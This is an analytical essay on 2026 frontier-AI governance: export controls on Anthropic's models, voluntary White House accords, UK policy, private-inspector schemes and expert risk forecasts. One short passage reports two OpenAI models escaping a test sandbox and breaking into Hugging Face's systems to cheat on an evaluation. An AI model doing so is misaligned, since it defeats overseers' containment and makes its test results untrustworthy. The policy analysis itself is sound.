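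The order relied on the president's authority over federal agencies, which lets him require them to offer a test but not force companies to take it. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the export control directive against Fable. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company, without public consultation, that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models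 for everyone.

The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both depend on the view that a foreigner who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

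The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign company can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a counterexample from ordinary software. The rule that treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

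Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal authority plausible on June 15, the day before the letter became public. Both later analyses, which discuss the letter's text, call the legal theory novel, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

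David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the way around Fable's safeguards could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the trick was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. The government published no test results, so outsiders had no good way to tell which account was right.

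Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Users regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases, 9to5Mac reported. A regulator might attach similar conditions to a licence, but it would normally have to apply them to Anthropic's competitors too.

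In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. No American AI company had received such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied without waiting for a letter, and on June 26 it released the model to only about 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI launched the model widely on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch.

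No legal order required this delay. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening. If a company cannot risk being shut down while the courts decide, a request backed by a doubtful legal power may work almost as well as requiring a licence.

In August the administration completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

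Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on social media on October 4. He did not say what powers it would have (The News International, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the FTC chairman helps lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October the force was telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

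On December 3 the force agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

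These deadlines come from a voluntary, nonbinding accord, but they might still gain some legal force through the FTC. If a company falsely told its customers that it had met the pledges, the commission could treat that as deception. Its chairman would then be enforcing promises he had helped negotiate, while his agency was already investigating two of the companies that made them.

### Worse than an "FDA for AI"?

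The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an agency that would approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs. It expects such an agency to come under the industry's influence, punish companies that politicians dislike and leave the law unclear. Yet it argues that the White House's informal process has most of these faults and is in some ways worse.

Cato's argument is mainly about procedure. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress has defined what it may do. Under a similar process, the government would have to publish its reasons, and a company could challenge them and appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, had no public standard to meet, could not have expected export controls as a penalty, and needed private talks to get its models back. Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and says companies have no real way to dispute its decisions.

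The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches nearly the same diagnosis in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It adds that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a company in which his family has invested. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and argues that Congress should therefore provide a clear, temporary power to do so, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

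Cato also wants a statute, but one that covers only significant risks and sets firm limits on officials. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects that any bill Congress passes would have to survive a possible presidential veto, and sees this as an opening for light-touch legislation.

Supporters of a dedicated regulator see the same events as evidence for one. When officials believed that a model was dangerous, no agency was responsible for judging it and no statute clearly applied, so they stretched export law to cover it. Like Sexton, these supporters conclude that vetting will happen anyway and should follow published rules. Cato argues that officials had too much discretion and that a permanent agency would give them more of it every day.

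Supporters of a dedicated regulator are right that relying on existing agencies was not a stable policy, since even an administration that had just recommended it abandoned it within weeks of a scare. But a regulator might not have done better. If Anthropic's account of the flaws is correct, the shutdown was an overreaction, and an agency whose officials expect blame for any disaster might have overreacted too. Published standards and a right of appeal would answer much of Cato's complaint, but Congress could impose them on the Commerce Department without creating a new agency.

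### Britain's sectoral approach

The United Kingdom chose the sectoral approach in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It created no AI regulator and did not put the principles into law. Ministers wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In their example, a chatbot that sorts complaints for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Ministers also feared that hasty legislation would hold back innovation.

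The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy have no regulator to apply the principles, or are only partly covered. In recruitment, for example, an applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects can invoke equality or data protection law, but no regulator oversees hiring as a whole. Regulators also have existing legal duties, and a regulator with a tight budget will probably put those ahead of the principles. In 2024 the government offered £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, which the House of Commons science committee considered clearly too little.

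That year, the government itself acknowledged that existing laws mostly apply to whoever deploys an AI system, even though a business that deploys a general-purpose model may not be able to find its dangers or fix them. The developer is better placed to do so, but no British regulator has the job of supervising frontier developers. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but more than two years later Britain had no such law. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but depends on their developers' cooperation.

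In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on November 30, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

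There is a reasonable argument for seeking an international agreement before passing a British law. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British law could set conditions for selling their models in Britain but would have much less influence over how they build them. However, Burnham warned that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction, and if he is right, waiting a year for diplomacy could do harm. Britain would also still need a national body under an international agreement, because someone would have to carry out or supervise the independent checks, with the legal power to inspect the companies, and no existing sectoral regulator has that job.

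## The case for private inspectors under public supervision

British drivers take their cars to a private garage for the yearly roadworthiness test. The government sets the test, authorises the garages and sends examiners to check on them, but it doesn't inspect most of the cars itself.

Some people want a similar arrangement for AI. They agree that developers should not judge their own models, but doubt that a public agency could hire enough good testers or keep up with products that change every few months. A private body can pay higher salaries and change its tests without waiting for a new regulation, while the government makes sure it does the job properly.

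Any such scheme must specify who writes the standard, who tests the model, who pays the tester and who can stop a release. The 2026 proposals differ widely on these points.

### A FINRA for frontier models

The usual template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

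In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a similar standards body for frontier models. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin. It would write tests for cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers, and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and highly paid staff.

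Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This approval regulation would go further than FINRA, which mainly polices how brokers behave and does not approve each investment they sell.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. In the game described earlier, both companies would have gained from being careful, but neither could trust the other's promise. A private agreement to slow down might also break antitrust law. A federally supervised body could avoid both problems, but only once membership was compulsory.

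The industry liked the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both called the plan thoughtful, and that even David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical reasons for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He has a point, because Hassabis gives no date for the change and doesn't say who would decide that the tests are good enough. While the system is voluntary, a developer that disliked its results could withdraw, which would give the body a reason to be lenient.

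A private body might not be able to make the final decision on whether a model is released. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private organisation can exercise alone. An AI standards body that blocked a model would probably also need an agency to review its decisions.

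### What became of the Treasury plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the story, carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger role in setting the standards. The AI companies wanted something more predictable than the improvised restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, and the banks wanted protection from AI hacking. It was unclear what the tests would be, who would pay for them, and what the SEC, whose expertise is in financial markets, would do about a dangerous model.

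In July, Trump's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. By September, the Treasury wanted the body to report to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks might treat the White House's separate voluntary tests as a seal of inspection, so even those could matter commercially.

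That month Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On September 25 he said that Bessent would not be his AI czar and that he planned to have an AI adviser and an "AI force" instead (The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026)). The AI force became the SI Force. By early December the administration had not set up anything like FINRA. The December accord keeps the Treasury plan's private inspectors, but not its common standard or its supervisor with legal powers.

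### Licensed auditors in California

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor that a government has licensed to check AI developers' safety measures. Unlike a single standards body, IVOs can compete with each other. To get a licence, an auditor submits its methods and evidence of its independence to the government, which can later withdraw the licence. Depending on the law, a bad audit might keep a developer's model off the market, weaken the developer's position in a lawsuit, or only embarrass the developer.

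Anthropic's June 2026 proposal shows how a strong version could work. Developers would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and publish its disagreements with the company's claims, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The government could then block a model that was too dangerous.

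California enacted a much weaker version. The June draft of its SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two standards for AI systems, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9 has no commission and no standards for the models themselves. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company may pay its auditor market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

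No developer has to hire an IVO. In court, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Scherer's scheme was also voluntary, but it rewarded certified companies with lower liability. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. That may be true, but the law will have little effect if nobody orders an audit.

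A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The legislature dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have banned auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards. At the end of 2026, California had passed the laws but had no registry and no designated IVOs, although Gadinis had written in September that the state had "registered the inspectors".

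### A market for regulation

The theory behind licensed private regulators is older than most of these bills. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first circulated it in 2019 and develop it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). They see two problems with the usual ways of regulating AI. Governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "no unfair discrimination" into requirements for a model. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but nobody elected them to decide what counts as unfair.

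Under this proposal, the government sets the outcome, for example a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve it, perhaps with their own AI tools for monitoring the cars. Every carmaker must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on price and efficiency. To keep them from competing on leniency, the government measures their results and suspends or revokes the licence of any that miss the target.

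Private inspectors under public supervision could attract investment in safety testing that a public agency would struggle to match. They might also work across borders. An inspector licensed in Canada and Japan could check a company once for both countries, and each government would still set its own goals.

The scheme works best when failures are common enough to measure. A government can compare accident rates among thousands of cars within months, but a catastrophe from a frontier model should be very rare. Suppose one private regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its clients at 1 percent, while a careless competitor lets it rise to 2 percent. After ten years, the first has a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the second has an 82 percent chance, so the government would most likely see no difference between them.

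Hadfield and Clark give the example of biological weapons, where a government-appointed group of experts would license companies to test whether models can be made to help with such weapons. The group would ask whether a company's methods justify "high confidence" that a model cannot be misused in this way, and would make the requirement more specific over time. This is sensible, but the government would again be judging methods, which it was supposed to be bad at. It would need fewer experts than a full testing agency, but they would have to be just as good.

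### Standards on the accounting model

Gadinis thinks AI companies have already built much of what a regulator would require. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release, and Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. He thinks the independent standard and the auditors are still missing.

His model is accounting. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was more or less a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee and was independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public authorities has been able to veto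 appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

This is encouraging evidence that a private board can become more independent under pressure. It also suggests that the pressure has to come from a public authority that can withhold something the board wants, since the club changed when it wanted the SEC's recognition.

The history of financial auditing is less encouraging. The United States had an independent accounting standards board when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while earning about as much from consulting and other services for the company as from the audit. Congress responded by creating a new board under the SEC to inspect audit firms. Private AI inspectors would probably need a similar board to inspect them.

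### Review by competitors

Musk's July 2026 proposal needs the least government involvement. The leading AI companies would discuss safety on a call every few weeks, and each would get a week or two of early access to its competitors' new models. The government would act only if a company reported a security problem that the developer was not fixing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Musk thinks an official without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model is safe to release.

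Competitors have the expertise to inspect each other's models, but they might be too eager to find faults, because delaying a rival's release gives them a lead. They could also learn a good deal about an unreleased product. Or they might go easy on each other, since today's reviewer has its own model under review next month. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already share information about threats, but they don't share unreleased models.

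The Fable affair was an unplanned trial of something like peer review. It began when another company reported a flaw, but nobody independent could settle how serious the flaw was. Peer review would have the same problem without a common standard and a neutral judge.

Early access also comes too late to prevent some accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. A review by competitors or by Hassabis's standards body in the weeks before release would not necessarily cover what a model does during development.

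The proposals compare as follows:

| | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hassabis's standards body** | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with government laboratories | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first, later the body |
| **Treasury plan** | The body, with the AI and finance industries | The body | Undecided | Undecided |
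| **California's IVOs** | Auditors propose their own methods | Licensed auditors | The developer | Nobody |
| **Regulatory markets** | Government sets outcomes, private regulators set technical rules | Private regulators | The developer | Private regulators, with powers from the government |
| **Accounting model** | An independent board | Audit firms | The audited company | Nobody directly |
| **Musk's peer review** | Nobody | Competitors | Presumably the competitors | The government, as a last resort |

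### When the inspected company pays

In most of these schemes the developers pay for the inspection. Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the securities, and could go to a competitor if they expected a better rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Eighty-three percent of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and blamed bad computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the drive for market share, a shortage of staff and the lack of meaningful public oversight.

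A simple inequality shows when payment by the client is dangerous. Suppose an inspector who fails a model loses a client worth *F*. If it passes a dangerous model instead, the government finds out with probability *q* and takes away a licence worth *L*. Strictness pays only if

*q* × *L* > *F*.

As a hypothetical example, a client might be worth $20 million to an inspector and the inspector's licence $100 million. The government would then have to catch more than one in five undeserved passes to deter an inspector that cares only about money from being lenient. California's ban on payments that depend on the result does not solve this, because the client can pay the full fee and hire a different inspector the next year.

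Changing who chooses and pays inspectors can make their reports more honest. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than measuring the dangers of a frontier model, but an inspector chosen and paid by an AI company would have much the same incentive to report favorably.

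FINRA is better protected than the rating agencies because a broker can't replace it with a more lenient competitor. Critics still think it is too soft on the industry that funds it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but FINRA's decision not to restrict any firms that year is at least a warning sign.

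### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator test in which one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic.

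The committee found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

Supporters of private inspection can fairly reply that these inspectors worked for Boeing. California's IVOs, by contrast, must be independent of the companies they assess, and Anthropic's proposal has a similar rule. Delegation also has defenders within aviation. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department judged that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective and had helped make flying very safe. Congress kept the system that December, but required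 the FAA to approve each company employee newly chosen to act on the agency's behalf.

The FAA is also the agency Musk and Amodei hold up as an example. It has decades of experience and still relies on the industry for much of its inspection, so a new AI regulator would almost certainly do the same. The regulator's staff would then have to know enough to notice when an inspector has missed something, and FAA staff did not know enough to do this with MCAS.

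### Keeping the standard, the tools and the tests apart

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, consider a body like FINRA a reasonable choice. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They name five questions that the proposals leave open:

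1. How can the body be independent if the industry funds it? FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from the industry, but their own interests can shift over time.
2. How should it handle secrets? Its findings could help an enemy, and early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. If the intelligence agencies controlled it, however, it could stop serving the public.
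3. Why should anyone else trust it? Allied governments may not accept an American body that the industry pays for, and the public also cares about jobs, privacy and inequality.
4. Can it get access and staff? Companies currently decide what evaluators see, one release at a time, and employ most of the people who could do the work.
5. Can anyone measure safety well enough? The science is immature, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as the model changes.

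Their main remedy is to separate three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body. Neutral organisations that take no money from AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for testing tools that all evaluators share, so that results are comparable. Public-interest institutions would then evaluate the models. They suggest pairing the RAND Corporation, which has long done classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

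The companies would also commit money and access together for several years, including access to models that they use only internally. A company could not cut the budget or withdraw access after a bad result. This would bring *F* in the inequality above close to zero, so the inspector would no longer need to fear losing a client. The commitment addresses the credit-rating problem better than adding public members to a board would.

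Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. Taxes or a compulsory levy on developers are the obvious candidates, and both need Congress. They also admit that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, and they recommend continuous monitoring and certifying a company's processes rather than one version of a model. This is more realistic, but a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. They also do not say who would stop a release after a bad evaluation. Someone in government would still need that power, and enough expertise to know when the evaluators are wrong.

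## How serious and how near experts think the risks are

When Musk argued for an AI referee in 2023, Bill Maher pointed out that the futurist Ray Kurzweil did not think AI was "a problem at all". According to The Daily Wire, Musk replied that some people want to live forever and think only a digital superintelligence could work out how, and that Kurzweil was probably one of them. Even if he is, he could still be right about how dangerous AI is.

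Maher's paraphrase was too strong. Kurzweil thinks AI is a problem people can manage. His book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) has a chapter called "Peril", which covers AI along with nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and nanotechnology. In 2014 he wrote in *Time* that people have a moral duty to realise the promise of AI while controlling its peril. He declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, because he found its criterion too vague and expected those who paused to fall behind those who did not. On Maher's show in 2024 he was fairly optimistic but granted that the technology has limits, according to InsideHook.

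Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029, which most researchers long considered far too early. How soon powerful AI will arrive is a separate question from how much harm it will do, and Kurzweil thinks it will probably not do much.

The size and timing of the risk both matter to a regulator. Suppose everyone agreed on a 10 percent chance of disaster by 2100. If that risk were spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, it would be about 0.14 percent a year, and a government could take five years to design a good agency. If nearly all of the risk fell in the next ten years, it would be about 1 percent a year, and designing the same agency would take up half of the dangerous period.

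### What recent panels expect

The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict. Its *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is designed to collect monthly numerical forecasts about AI from experts and the public that the institute can later score. The second round, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and 1,022 members of the public.

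Fewer than half of the experts were computer scientists or worked in industry, but this may not matter much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences among the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about two very different sizes of harm in its ninth round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both think there is an even chance that it comes by 2035 and a one in four chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians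 gives roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031.

Fifty deaths is close to the threshold for a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with military systems the next most common answer. Some of these events could happen without a frontier model, so a regulator that covered only frontier models wouldn't prevent all of them.

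The larger harm is a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The institute asked about it under two assumptions. In the slow world, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| Chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
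|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Aigazine reported that the panel's experts put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23 percent. If progress were slow in every other case, the overall chance of the catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2, or about 3.8 percent. It should be somewhat higher, because progress could also fall between slow and rapid. Combining medians like this is crude, but it gives an idea of what a fairly mainstream group of experts believes. Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so a 3.8 percent chance of the catastrophe means an expected loss of about 31 million lives.

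Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, obtained much higher estimates for the near future. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated the risks in their own fields, covering 24 kinds of AI risk in total. If companies and governments take no further measures specific to AI, the experts on average saw a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. They put the chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. For 18 of the 24 risks, they estimated at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm.

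The LEAP experts' estimate for 2030 was at most 1 percent. The two results are compatible because Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic anything that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, as Hurricane Katrina did, or does comparable damage to things like democracy. They also reported means, which a few very worried people can raise, while LEAP reported medians. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

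The experts also estimated the risks assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5 to 12 percent, and their estimate for unsafe competition between developers fell from about 17 to 7 percent. So these experts think such efforts could cut the first risk by nearly half and the second by more than half. These reductions are not estimates of *r*, the share of harm that a dedicated regulator would remove beyond the best alternative, because the efforts could come from companies or existing agencies. The study also didn't specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

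The experts assigned the highest responsibility for addressing most of the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the wider public the most exposed. This supports Musk's view that companies impose risks on people who have little say, though it doesn't show that a regulator would succeed.

### How the question changes the answer

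The best-known figure in this debate is a 5 percent chance of human extinction. It comes from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The respondents had all published at leading AI venues and made up about 15 percent of those invited.

One survey asked different researchers slightly different questions. Some gave the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Others gave the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. The second group probably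 gave higher answers because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

The wording had an even larger effect on the dates. When the researchers asked for the year in which machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, it was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The forecast for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier since the previous year's survey. Both dates are therefore weak evidence for creating a regulator.

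Another problem is that most of the researchers invited did not reply. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If we use the lower figure, the share of all invited researchers who held that view could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if none of those who did not reply agreed, to 91 percent, if all of them did. The true share is surely well inside that range, but we cannot tell where from the survey alone.

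Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that AI Impacts' survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts thinks critics underestimate how robust its method is, and answered the main objections in its *FAQ*. The researchers offered payment and revealed little about the questions in advance, which should have kept worried people from dominating the sample. These steps probably helped, but they can't rule out bias.

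*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard survey that put nearly the same question to people who had come to hear about the existential risk of AI. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times that of the researchers. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since the researchers were asked may explain part of the gap, but the main reason is probably self-selection, since people who think AI is harmless seldom attend such events.

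The format of the question sways ordinary people even more. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's experiments, the public's median estimate of the risk of extinction dropped from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the researchers phrased the question differently, which suggests that such estimates mostly reflect how the question is asked.

Forecasting tournaments try to get better estimates by paying people for accuracy and making them explain their reasons. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on several dangers from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the figures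 were 12 and about 2 percent.

Selection may explain part of this gap too. About 42 percent of the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Only 9 percent of the superforecasters had. Experts who worry about AI may join the movement, or the movement may make them worry, so it's hard to know how much to discount their answers.

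By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. However, both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. An AI reached that level in July 2025. A good general forecasting record is therefore a poor reason to trust the superforecasters' lower numbers on AI, although underestimating AI's progress in mathematics does not show that they were wrong about extinction.

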